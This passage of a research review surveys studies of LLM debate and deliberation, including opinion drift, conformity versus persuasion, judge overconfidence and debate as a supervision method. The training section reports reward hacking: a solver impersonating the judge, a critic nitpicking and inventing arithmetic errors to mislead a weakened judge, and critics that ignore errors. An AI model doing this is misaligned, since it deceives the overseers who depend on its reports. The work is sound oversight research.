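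The debaters grew closer in all six models except Grok 4.1 Fast, mostly after a single round. The fixed points often lay near the opinion the model gave when it had no assigned position. In every model, the pull towards $b$ alone explained more of the movement than any other single term. For GPT-4o-mini and Grok, the two most capable models, the partner's estimated effect was at least as large as the prior's, but these models also moved the least.

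Fine-tuning moved the fixed point here as well. The researchers trained five versions of Mixtral on Telegram messages, each with a different level of agreement that climate change matters. Only the version trained to disagree strongly had a fixed point on the negative side. When the researchers merely told a model to disagree strongly, it still moved toward the positive side.

Some of the models, especially Llama 3.1 8B, also tended to agree with both a statement and its negation. This tendency could distort studies that use a single wording, but it can't easily explain the partisans' drift, since Republican ratings rose on climate change and fell on illegal immigration.

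Larger groups show a similar pattern. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026), a shared pull towards one opinion fitted the data better than stubbornness or a preference for like-minded neighbours, although neighbours had some influence. That pull may include effects of the prompt and of how the researchers measured opinions, so "prior" partly describes whatever the agents have in common. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that in some model families, opinions moved outside the range of the starting positions, which would not happen if the debaters only compromised.

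### When only one debater has a side

Assigning a side to only one debater makes it easier to see which debater changes position. In *To Manipulate or Not*, Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil (2026) ran 480 debates of 20 rounds each on what causes climate change. One debater had to argue for human causes, for natural causes or for neutrality, while the other could take any view. The models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's older Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in all four possible pairings across the two roles. Both debaters privately rated their own position on a scale from 0 (strongest support for natural causes) to 6 (strongest support for human causes).

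| Free debater | Assigned debater | Free debater's shift | Assigned debater's shift | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Luna | −0.11 | +1.23 | 1.47 | 0.21 |
| Gemini | Gemini | −0.63 | +0.07 | 1.85 | 1.60 |
| Luna | Gemini | +0.03 | −0.79 | 2.20 | 3.03 |
| Gemini | Luna | −0.93 | +1.16 | 1.63 | 2.33 |

When two copies of Luna talked, the free copy hardly moved from its starting rating, which averaged 5.91 for Luna, and the assigned copy moved almost all the way to that rating. The small gap between them therefore doesn't by itself show that they collaborated. Luna moved nearly as far when its partner was Gemini, even though Gemini was shifting towards natural causes at the time, so Luna's return to human causes didn't depend on a partner that argued for them.

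Gemini fits this account less well. As a free debater, it began with an average rating of 4.72, then shifted towards natural causes with both partners, so its opening rating was a poor predictor of its final one.

In each reply, a debater also had to state whether it accepted, rejected or ignored the other's argument. Free debaters accepted 90.4% of the time and assigned ones 87.2%. Over all 480 debates, the average gap was 1.79 both before and after the debate. Some assigned debaters were also told to manipulate and persuade their partner, but this had no reliable effect on how far either side moved.

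### Drift without a partner

If models drift mainly because of their prior, they should drift even when they cannot read each other. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models, including GPT-6 Sol. Each group had six simulated Korean citizens, three on each side of a policy question, such as whether to protect the environment through tougher penalties or voluntary efforts. After each of three rounds, every citizen privately chose a side again.

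Between 35% and 50% of agents switched sides. In a version of the self-reflection control, the same agents wrote their contributions but saw only their own earlier ones, and for five of the six models the rooms ended with nearly the same result. The starting mix of positions also mattered little. On six of seven questions, rooms that began unanimous for one side, unanimous for the other or evenly split ended with similar results, sometimes with a majority for a position that no agent had held at the start. Other agents did have a small effect, equal to about a third of an agent per room, mostly on the question where the citizens had been most divided beforehand.

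These agents changed sides so readily partly because their prompts did not mention their starting positions. When Jang and colleagues added a line restating the position, switching fell sharply in every model, including for agents whose position the researchers had chosen. This effect depended largely on agents seeing their own earlier contributions. Hiding these when an agent chose a side brought much of the switching back, while hiding an ally's did not. Qwen 72B's resistance to Llama had likewise depended on having its own earlier answer in the prompt. How firmly a model keeps to an assigned role can therefore depend on how often its prompt repeats the role.

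### Twenty turns between different models

Different models may have different priors, so pairing them can show whether one pulls the other towards its own habits. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) compared conversations between different models (mixed-play) with conversations between copies of the same model (self-play) over 20 turns. Their 20 topics ranged from the death penalty and medical aid in dying to zoos and Pokémon Go. They assigned one model to support and the other to oppose, and gave each model reasons for its side from ProCon.org.

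The prompt described a lively online forum and asked for thoughtful, well-reasoned opinions. It then told each model, "Intrinsically, you believe in this viewpoint", and gave the reasons. Many judged debates forbid conceding, but this prompt did not. In a comparison run, two copies of a model served as "discussants" on the same topics, with no side to defend.

The researchers converted each message into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar wording and content. They subtracted the average for each topic, so the result reflected how a model writes more than what it was debating. In self-play, each model's endpoints, the embeddings of its final messages, tended to cluster in their own region. The neutral discussions separated by model in the same way, so the opposing roles did not create the pattern.

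These regions reflect real tendencies, but they overlap a good deal, and Ko and Geiping's term "attractor-like basins" suggests a cleaner separation than the data support. Their main score divides the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's own endpoints, and they treat values above 1 as a sign of separation. But that distance always includes the model's own spread, so the score cannot fall below 1. On a stricter version, which measures from the centre of a model's region, four of the eight models scored below 1, which means another model's endpoints were closer to that centre than the model's own.

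#### Contraction, pull and dominance

For models $A$ and $B$, let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be their self-play endpoints on a topic, and let $m_A$ and $m_B$ be their endpoints after debating each other. **Pair contraction** is how much closer together they finish than in self-play:

$$C = 1 - \frac{\lVert m_A - m_B\rVert}{\lVert s_A - s_B\rVert}.$$

**Partnerward pull** is how far a model has moved along the line from its own self-play endpoint to its partner's:

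$$\alpha_A = \frac{(m_A - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A\rVert^2}.$$

A value of 0 means the model doesn't move towards its partner, and 1 means it moves all the way to its partner's position. The dominance of $A$ over $B$ is $\alpha_B - \alpha_A$, which is positive when $B$ moves further towards $A$ than $A$ moves towards $B$.

Suppose $A$'s self-play endpoint is at 0 and $B$'s is at 10. When they debate each other, $A$ finishes at 2 and $B$ at 5. $A$'s pull is then 0.2 and $B$'s is 0.5, so $A$'s dominance is 0.3. The distance between them falls from 10 to 3, so contraction is 70%.

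But embeddings have many dimensions, and models also move sideways. If $A$ had ended 6 units to one side of the line and $B$ 6 units to the other, they would be about 12.4 units apart. Pull and dominance would be unchanged, but contraction would be −24%. So one model can pull another in its direction while the two move further apart.

Unlike FORD's measure of dominance, this one does not count concessions, so *directional dominance* is a better name for it. A model can score high on it without changing any of its partner's views, as long as the partner starts to write more like the model.

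Average contraction over the 17 pairings was 23.6%. The table shows some of them.

| Pair | Pair contraction | Model with directional dominance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano | 68.0% | GPT-4o mini (0.364) |
| GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash | 52.7% | GPT-4o mini (0.245) |
| Gemini Flash and Claude Haiku | 36.6% | Claude Haiku (0.484) |
| Qwen 3.5 and Claude Haiku | 26.9% | Claude Haiku (0.042, not clearly above zero) |
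| Nemotron and Claude Haiku | 4.0% | Claude Haiku (0.538) |
| Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash | −1.3% | Gemini Flash (0.332) |

Claude Haiku moved least towards its partners, with an average pull of 0.266. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.665, but it was paired only with GPT-4o mini and may not move as much with other partners.

These numbers depend on the averaging method. When Ko and Geiping averaged the endpoints over topics before comparing them, contraction rose to 44.0%, and directional dominance changed sign in 7 of the 17 pairings. They rightly prefer the topic-by-topic figures.

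Pull is also biased. A model's final message varies from run to run, so its self-play endpoint can lie too far from the partner's in some runs and too near in others. A second run of self-play, measured from that noisy endpoint, would on average show some pull even with no partner involved. The bias is larger for models whose messages vary more, so those models could seem more malleable than they are. Contraction is the safer measure because it compares two distances that both contain this noise.

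### Similar style, different positions

The models often picked up each other's manner of speaking. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the others did, and its partners began to do the same. In a debate about banning mobile phones in schools, it asked whether the two models had really tested their consensus. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite praised the question and began to analyse the conversation too. Other pairs settled into exchanging compliments. GPT-4o mini and Gemini stopped arguing about school uniforms and ended their debate by thanking each other, turn after turn, for their inspiring dedication.

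A model acting as judge scored how much each message agreed with the previous one, on a scale from −1 to 1. Across all conversations, the average rose from 0.28 in the opening turns to 0.69 in the closing ones, while rebuttals fell by more than half. The overlap in wording between consecutive messages also rose, reaching between 0.67 and 0.85 for GPT, Gemini and Nemotron but only about 0.2 for Grok and Claude, on a scale where 1 is identical text. Similarity of meaning stayed flat or fell in several cases.

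None of this shows that the models agreed on the question. "I value your point, but the death penalty deters murder" and "I value your point, but the death penalty does not deter murder" are opposite answers, but they share nearly all their words and would probably lie close together in an embedding. The judge's score doesn't show agreement on the question either, because it compares a message only with the one before it, and a supporter of the death penalty can endorse a remark about fair trials without changing sides. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* also found that reported agreement varied widely while positions rarely changed.

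Ko and Geiping therefore measured stance separately. After every turn, each model saw the conversation so far and rated six statements about the topic from 1 to 5. Without assigned sides, the models settled at different levels. Grok 4.1 stayed on the supportive side, and Claude Haiku stayed below the midpoint of 3. Their views did not grow more and more extreme as they talked.

With assigned sides in mixed-play, the results varied by model:

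- Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to weaken towards neutral in both roles.
- In some debates GPT reversed its role, and became more supportive over the conversation although its instructions were to oppose.
- Grok held a strongly supportive stance throughout.

When a model's stance weakens in both roles, it looks most like compromise, but a prior near the midpoint would also produce this. GPT's reversal is harder to explain as compromise, because meeting a partner halfway doesn't require switching sides. Grok's persistence as a supporter is weaker evidence of firmness than it seems, because Grok also leaned toward support when it had no assigned role. Grok's conversations do show a difference between style and stance. They grew more similar in the embedding while the supporter and opposer kept different positions on the question, and Grok's own agreement score rose from −0.12 early on to 0.36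 late.

A debater can also soften its position without changing sides. *Beyond Preset Identities* (2026) describes "selective stance accommodation", in which an agent moves towards an opposing argument and acknowledges the concern behind it, but still expresses its assigned side. This would appear as drift on a 0–10 rating but not in a count of switched sides.

Newer models can keep opposite positions for a whole conversation. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) describes two Gemini 3.1 Pro agents discussing whether a non-governmental organisation should make a climate endorsement. One supported it and the other opposed it in all five turns, both publicly and in confidential answers. This was a single conversation, in a condition designed to reinforce each agent's persona, so the setup may explain their firmness as much as the model does.

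## Debates in which each model tries to win over a judge

In open discussion, a model that drifts away from its assigned side loses nothing by it. In a judged debate it probably loses the debate, because the two positions are opposed and the judge accepts only one of them. (Researchers add judges to some answer-seeking debates too, but there the judge settles the answer, and the debaters aren't competing for its vote.)

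The judging criteria can make a debate more competitive. Prasad and Nguyen told their judges to identify every major clash between the teams, quote each side's statements on it and weigh the logic and evidence. A point that both teams accept is not a clash, so neither team gained anything by finding common ground.

### The rule against conceding

Some researchers also forbid debaters from conceding. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. Their prompt included the line "You are not allowed to concede or abandon your stance", and the debaters saw it again before every turn.

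Under a rule against conceding, the absence of agreement is very weak evidence of a model's disposition. If an accommodating model obeys the rule in 95% of debates and a combative one in 99%, a debate without a concession raises the odds that the model is combative by a factor of only about 1.04 (0.99/0.95). A concession would be much more informative, since the accommodating model is five times as likely to make one. But experimenters have good reason to get rid of concessions, as Khan and colleagues tried to do in some of their runs.

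A debater can also obey the rule and still concede the substance of its case. The same group guarded against this in a later study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true claim about a scientific or technological development, and another defended a false one. On supersonic aircraft, for example, the true claim was that US policy in the 1970s constrained an existing market, and the false claim was that it focused on exploratory research. A debater on the false side might argue that limits on commercial flights left room mainly for research, which implicitly accepts that there was a market to limit.

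The researchers tied each side to a broader position. In this case, one side held that supersonic aircraft had existed and the other that they never had. They explained that developers train these models to be truthful, so the debaters might otherwise say the same thing in different words. This precaution is better evidence of what the researchers expected than of what the models would have done without it.

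### Both debaters expect to win

A debater that is forbidden to concede to the judge can still privately report doubts about winning. Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 three-round policy debates among ten models and had each debater privately rate its chance of winning from 0 to 100 after every round. The average rating began at 72.9% and rose to about 83%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their chances at 75% or more.

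Since every debate has one winner and one loser, the two debaters' chances of winning average 50%, even when one model is much stronger. If a strong debater is right to claim an 80% chance, its opponent should claim 20%. On average, the debaters were therefore about 23 points too confident at the start and 33 at the end.

Models were also overconfident when they debated copies of themselves, where neither side could have been the stronger model. Their average estimate of their chance of winning rose from 64.1% to 75.2% during the debate. When the researchers told them that their chance was exactly 50%, the average started at 50.0% but still rose to 57.1%.

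These numbers are forecasts, so they don't measure competitiveness. A debater can want to win and still be pessimistic about its chances, or overrate its own arguments with no interest in winning. It is safer to describe the models as poorly calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities don't match actual frequencies, because that is true whatever the cause.

One possible cause is role-play. The prompt tells the model to act as a debater trying to win, and the model may rate its chances as that debater would, even though the opponent couldn't see the rating. One could test this by giving the finished transcript to the same model without assigning it a side, and asking in separate runs how likely each team is to win. If the two answers add up to about 100%, the role is probably responsible. If they still add up to 150%, the model overrates whichever side it is asked about.

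Models here became more confident of winning after reading a rival's case, whereas models in FORD often adopted the rival's answer. The two results are compatible because a debater can think its opponent is right and still expect to win.

### Choosing a side to please the judge

In most judged debates, researchers assign the sides, which hides what the models would have chosen. In a 2025 study, Carro and colleagues first tried to establish what each model believed, then let it choose a side.

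Carro and colleagues put 300 questions to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. One question was whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Each model answered every question five times, and its most common answer counted as its prior belief. The researchers then paraphrased the questions and dropped any that a model then answered inconsistently, which left 145. A "belief" here is therefore a stable answer, and the researchers admit that this is a fairly weak measure of belief.

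Before a debate, the researchers gave the model a description of the judge that conflicted with the model's belief. In one example, the model had put professional duty above retribution, so they described the judge as vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. The model then chose which side to defend. All four models rarely abandoned their earlier answer when they had no description of the judge, but did so much more often when they had one that conflicted with their belief.

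Carro and colleagues call this sycophancy, but it is also a sensible tactic, since the prompt told the model that its goal was to convince the judge and win the game. A lawyer who picks the argument most likely to appeal to a judge is not being deferential. Having an opponent also did not affect all the models in the same way. Claude and Gemini switched sides more often in *consultancy*, where a single model argues to the judge without an opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

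It is also unclear whether pandering would have helped a debater win, because only the debaters received the description. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was not asked to play that character and was instructed to be objective.

### Arguing against a prior belief

The same debates offer a test of whether models argue better for what they believe. Carro and colleagues rated the debaters on the Elo scale, which chess players use to compare their strength. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the first should win with probability

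$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}.$$

In debates where both sides wrote simultaneously, o3 had a rating of +110.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 had +12.9, so o3 should beat Claude about 64% of the time. All four models had higher ratings when they defended their own belief. Carro and colleagues take this as support for a central assumption of debate as a safety method, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

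The judge's own opinions may explain much of the difference. In these debates, the judge decided each question 24 times, with different debaters on each side, and picked the same answer 84.5% of the time on average. Many of the questions have a conventional answer, such as whether a judge in court should accept a bribe. If the debaters and the judge all hold the conventional view, a debater arguing for its own belief will win more often even if its arguments are no better. A cleaner test would use only questions on which two debaters hold opposite beliefs and compare how each does when defending the same side.

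However, when GPT-5 compared arguments that the same model had written for and against its own belief on the same question, without knowing which was which, it tended to find the arguments against the belief clearer and more relevant, with more evidence and examples. They were also more aggressive towards the opponent. How forcefully a model argues is therefore a poor sign of what it believes, and perhaps also of how competitive it is. An unpopular side may simply need more evidence and have more to attack.

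When the debaters took turns, so that the second could answer the first within each round, the judge significantly favoured the second speaker in every pairing except o3 against Gemini.

### Two copies and a neutral third

Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2025), in *Bias in the Mirror*, had two copies of the same model argue opposite sides of a statement for four turns. A third copy, which argued neither side, served as the audience and rated its agreement with the statement from −10 to 10 before and after reading the debate. Most of the statements came from the Political Compass, a questionnaire about political views. Others concerned misinformation or were nonsense, such as the claim that drawing circles is much healthier than drawing triangles.

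In a second version, the copy defending the third copy's initial view argued badly on purpose, with hesitation, vague claims and faulty logic. If the third copy responds to the quality of arguments, its view should shift more in this debate than in a fair one. The table shows the average shift for some of the models, and the shift when the researchers only rephrased the question.

| Model | Rephrased question | Fair debate | Lopsided debate |
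|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.09 | 2.49 | 3.39 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 1.85 | 4.79 |
| Llama, 70B | 0.28 | 3.45 | 3.60 |
| Llama, smallest version | 0.34 | 8.82 | 8.91 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

Mistral Large behaved as expected. The smallest Llama's ratings moved almost nine points on a 20-point scale in both versions, so the quality of its own side's case seems to have made little difference. Its first ratings had barely varied when the question was repeated (standard deviation 0.09), so a model can answer consistently and still change its answer after one debate. Qwen2's ratings moved less after a debate than after a change of wording.

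These shifts are better evidence about the listener than about the debaters. Rennard and colleagues present the two copies as trying to persuade the third, but in their published prompts they only assign each copy an opinion and ask it to rebut the other, without mentioning a listener or a prize. The copies were opponents because the instructions gave them opposite opinions. Since both debaters are the same model, their opposition can't reflect a difference in belief.

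### Training debaters to win

Training gives a better idea of what happens when winning has consequences for the model.

In the early work on reading comprehension, Khan and colleagues selected persuasive arguments but did not train the debaters on their wins. Language model judges reached 76% accuracy, and more persuasive debaters led to more accurate judgments. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained the debaters, who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The training also made the judge more accurate.

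In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. As the solver, the model wrote a solution, and as the critic, it argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, $r$, and the critic's was $1-r$.

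These payoffs give the critic an incentive to dispute even a correct solution. If it honestly confirms the solution, all eight votes will probably go to the solver, and the critic will get nothing. If it finds a quibble that wins a single vote, it gets 0.125.

The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later. Kenton and colleagues tried two prompts. One told the critic to confirm correct solutions and raise only material flaws, and the other told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. Training led to the same behaviour under both, including nitpicking about the wording of the problem. The early concessions may not reflect a cooperative disposition, since the first prompt asked for them. Their disappearance under that prompt is good evidence that a reward can override an instruction to agree.

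Payoffs also overrode instructions to fail. When a prompt told the solver to give wrong answers, it did so at first, and sometimes even revealed that it was supposed to be wrong. By late in training, it ignored the prompt and solved the problems correctly. But the payoff did not always make the debaters more honest. Kenton and colleagues also told the critic to mislead a judge they had weakened by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words. The critic invented arithmetic errors, and training never corrected this because the judge kept believing it.

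A single model learned both to defend solutions and to attack them. It is hard to classify such a model as cooperative or competitive, because its behavior in a debate depends on its role and what that role is rewarded for.

The rivalry between solver and critic did protect the judge. A solver trained without a critic learned to win the judge's approval by means other than correct answers, such as inserting remarks that impersonated the judge. It did this in about 90% of cases by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the solver's accuracy eventually fell while its reward kept rising. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the solver directly for correct answers. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, but accuracy also held up as training went on. That matters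 more, because people who need a judge usually have no answer key to show them when to stop training.

The debates also needed a word limit to be fair. Without one, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, which the judge found convincing. Kenton and colleagues think training debaters will probably teach them to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

### What the judge loses when debaters agree

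Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. A judge who can't find an error alone may still recognise it once a debater points it out, so the method depends on at least one debater doing so.

Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 answers wrong, its critic spots 20 of the errors, and the judge rejects an answer only when the critic objects. If the critic reports every error it spots, the judge accepts 10 wrong answers, but if it ignores half of those errors to avoid disagreeing, the judge accepts 20. The judge has no warning of this, because the debaters also agree when an answer is right.

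A different problem arises when a critic objects to right and wrong answers alike. The judge then learns nothing from the fact that it objects, and has to check what it says. The ideal critic therefore agrees when the answer is right, but a zero-sum payoff discourages this.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model propose an answer and a second copy, the critic, choose whether to agree or disagree. Neither could change sides afterwards. A weaker judge then labelled the answer correct or incorrect. Both models could win or both could lose, so the debate was not zero-sum.

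The table compares how well the judge performed in debate and in consultancy, where only the proposer argued. The measure, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly even if most answers are right. The coding tasks came from programming contests, and the logic tasks came from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles.

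| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in macro-F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two small changes are not statistically significant. In the three pairings that improved, the judge approved fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objection without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the three that improved were also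 the most capable.

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. The benefit came almost entirely from the critic's first, independent assessment, so a longer debate seems unnecessary when the models are not being trained. This may not hold during training. Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped when they weakened the judge. In preliminary runs that allowed draws, debate did no better than training without a critic, though they did not study this in detail.

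The results of a debate depend on the judge as well as the debaters. In their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues asked people and weaker models which of two claims was true, before and after they read a debate. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but did not improve after consultancy. About half of them had begun with a false belief about the topic, so the debates corrected many misconceptions, though 57.6% is not far above chance. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was just short of statistical significance.

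Using several judges doesn't remove the risk of premature agreement, because judges who confer can also give way to one another. In panels of similar judges, minorities with the right answer abandoned it more often than minorities with the wrong answer corrected it, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels.

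## Telling persuasion apart from conformity and unstable answers

When a debater or judge abandons its answer after hearing from others, one can rarely tell from the transcript, and never from INCON, whether the cause was persuasion, conformity or an unstable answer. In *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) compared agents' private answers before and after a discussion, which helps separate what an agent says in the group from what it answers alone. Finding out whether the answer would have changed anyway also requires a run with no discussion.

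Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, built their experiment around such a run, the self-reflection control.

### One first answer, three second answers

Five copies of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, separately answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. They agreed on 3,860 of them. Hao and colleagues kept the other 1,040, which gave them 5,200 agent-question pairs.

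Each agent then answered again in three separate runs that all started from the same first answer:

- In the **self-reflection** run, the agent saw the question and its own previous answer.
- In the **stance-only** run, it also saw the answers of its four peers.
- In the **full-reasoning** run, it saw the peers' answers and their reasoning.

All three prompts ended with the same request to reconsider the question. None mentioned a majority or suggested that the peers were reliable.

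Comparing the runs shows why an agent changed its answer. An agent that changes its answer in the self-reflection run has an unstable answer. If it keeps its answer there but switches to a peer's answer in the stance-only run, Hao and colleagues count this as **strict conformity**, since the agent saw no reasoning for the peer's answer. If it switches only in the full-reasoning run, they attribute the change to the peer's reasoning.

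| Response pattern | Pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answer without seeing peers | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Stable alone, adopted a peer's answer on sight | 960 | 18.5% |
| Adopted a peer's answer only when shown reasoning | 487 | 9.4% |
| Kept its answer throughout | 1,687 | 32.4% |
| Other | 143 | 2.8% |

The rate of strict conformity is 960 out of the 3,277 stable pairs, or 29.3%.

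Conformity would look much more common without the control. In the stance-only run, agents moved to a peer's answer in 2,141 of the 5,200 cases (41%). In 1,181 of those cases, the agent had also changed its answer when it saw no peers. That leaves 960 strict cases, less than half the raw count.

Subtracting one rate of change from the other doesn't isolate conformity, as the results for Qwen3-Plus show. It changed 74.1% of its answers in the self-reflection run but only 47.8% in the stance-only run, so subtraction would give a negative amount of conformity. Yet it switched 38.7% of its stable answers to a peer's. Peers probably kept it from changing some of its unstable answers, perhaps by confirming them, and led it to change some of its stable ones.

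The rates vary widely between models and between tests. GPQA-Diamond, the other test in the table, is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Test | Changed without peers | Strict conformity among stable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | MMLU-Pro | 37.0% | 29.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MMLU-Pro | 11.9% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-Plus | MMLU-Pro | 74.1% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o | GPQA-Diamond | 39.2% | 29.2% |
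| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPQA-Diamond | 40.3% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-Plus | GPQA-Diamond | 52.9% | 20.0% |

The models also faced different questions, because each continued only with the questions on which its own copies disagreed. DeepSeek's copies disagreed on 141 of the 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. Copies of a model can disagree only where its answers vary, so this selection favours unstable answers.

#### What the control does and doesn't remove

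The self-reflection run causes some of the answer changes it measures, because a request to reconsider can imply that the first answer was wrong. Hao and colleagues tested this on GPQA-Diamond by giving GPT-4o its previous answer and varying only the last instruction. The model changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. Both rates are below 39.2% partly because they cover all 198 questions, including those on which the copies had agreed.

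The control also relies on a single run. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of changing its answer whenever it reconsiders. It will pass the stability test 70% of the time, and may then switch to a peer's answer by chance in the stance-only run. Strict conformity would count this as peer influence. The opposite error happens when an agent changes its answer by chance in the self-reflection run, because any influence its peers had on it is then not counted.

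The control helps answer a question FORD left open, whether reconsidering alone improves answers. GPT-4o changed 206 of its 525 answers on GPQA-Diamond when it reconsidered without peers. The published percentages imply that 64 changes were corrections, 58 were new errors and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another. The net gain was only six correct answers, which makes it a little less likely that FORD's much larger gains came from reconsideration alone, though FORD used other models and easier questions.

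### Corrections and new errors

The 960 cases of strict conformity on MMLU-Pro consist of 349 corrections, 295 new errors and 316 moves from one wrong answer to another. Conforming therefore gave agents a net gain of 54 correct answers. Corrections made up 54.2% of the changes that affected accuracy (95% confidence interval 50.5% to 57.9%). They were also at least as common as new errors for the other models and tests, but those samples are too small to establish which is more common.

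Summaries of this work may present conformity as more harmful because its first version did. That version, from June 2026, called conformity predominantly harmful and reported that 63.6% of changes were from correct to wrong. Adding the 316 changes between wrong answers to the 295 from correct to wrong gives this figure ($611/960$), but switching between wrong answers doesn't make an agent less accurate. The October revision reports the three kinds of change separately and no longer concludes that conformity is mostly harmful.

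Even the revised split understates how well agents used correct information. An agent with a wrong answer can adopt the right one only if a peer has it, and for 891 of the 1,811 stable wrong answers (49%), no peer did. A fairer comparison excludes those cases. It also accounts for support, the number of peers who share the agent's answer, because agents with more support changed their answers less often.

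| Peers sharing the agent's answer | Correct agents who adopted a wrong answer | Wrong agents who adopted the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4% | 60.1% |
| 1 | 41.6% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 34.0% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 18.9% |

With the same mix of support in both groups, these rates average about 24% for harmful changes and 33% for corrections. In the bottom row, an agent has three allies and one dissenting peer, and it follows the dissenter three times as often when the dissenter is right. The agent saw no argument, so the answer itself must have had some effect. Perhaps seeing the correct option led the agent to work out why it was correct. That would count as strict conformity, even though it is neither persuasion by a peer nor simple deference.

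### The number of peers with the correct answer

The table can't show that support from other agents is what keeps an agent from changing its answer. All five agents are copies of one model, so if four of them give the same answer, the model probably has fairly high confidence in it. An agent with no allies may change its answer because it is outnumbered or because its confidence was low from the start.

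Hao and colleagues separated these explanations by choosing the peers' answers themselves. They took 250 questions on which a GPT-4o agent had given a wrong answer and kept it in the self-reflection run. Each agent answered four times from the same starting point. Only the mix of peer answers changed, and no peer gave reasons.

In the baseline condition, three peers agreed on a wrong answer different from the agent's, and the fourth gave yet another wrong answer. The agent reached the correct answer 5.6% of the time. When the fourth peer gave the correct answer instead, accuracy rose to 14.0%. As more peers gave the correct answer, accuracy rose to 61.2% and then 89.2%.

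Since the agent and question stayed the same, differences in difficulty or initial certainty can't explain this gradient. The increase from 5.6% to 14.0% came from making the correct answer available while three peers still agreed on a different one. The much larger increases afterwards came as support shifted from the wrong majority to the correct answer. These agents conformed in the sense that they moved to an answer without needing reasons for it, and nearly nine in ten ended up right.

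The value of following a majority depends on how good its answer is, as in Estornell and Liu's debates. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compares the quality of the majority's answer with that of the agent's previous answer. In its language model groups, following a majority with a better answer was associated with a collective gain, and following one with a worse answer with a collective loss. A single such event could determine whether the group gained or lost.

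An instruction to resist peers therefore has mixed effects. Hao and colleagues told some agents, "Do not change your answer merely because other agents selected a different option." They first tested this on agents that had started with the correct answer and were at high risk of losing it. The instruction reduced the share that switched to a wrong answer from 52.7% to 39.1%, but almost anything that discourages change will help agents that start out correct. When the researchers chose agents without using the answer key, as one would have to in practice, the instruction prevented corrections as well as errors and did not detectably improve accuracy.

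### Persuasion by reasons

The 487 agents that changed their answers only after reading their peers' reasoning are the most likely to have been persuaded. But they may have been responding to something other than the reasoning, such as the text's length or confident tone.

To examine this, Hao and colleagues wrote peer messages for 500 questions. They told each agent that its previous answer had been the correct one and showed it a single peer with a wrong answer. The peer gave only the answer, asserted it, added generic text that didn't help solve the question (such as that the answer "fits the overall context of the question"), or gave a plausible but mistaken argument. The table shows how often the agent's final answer was correct.

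| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
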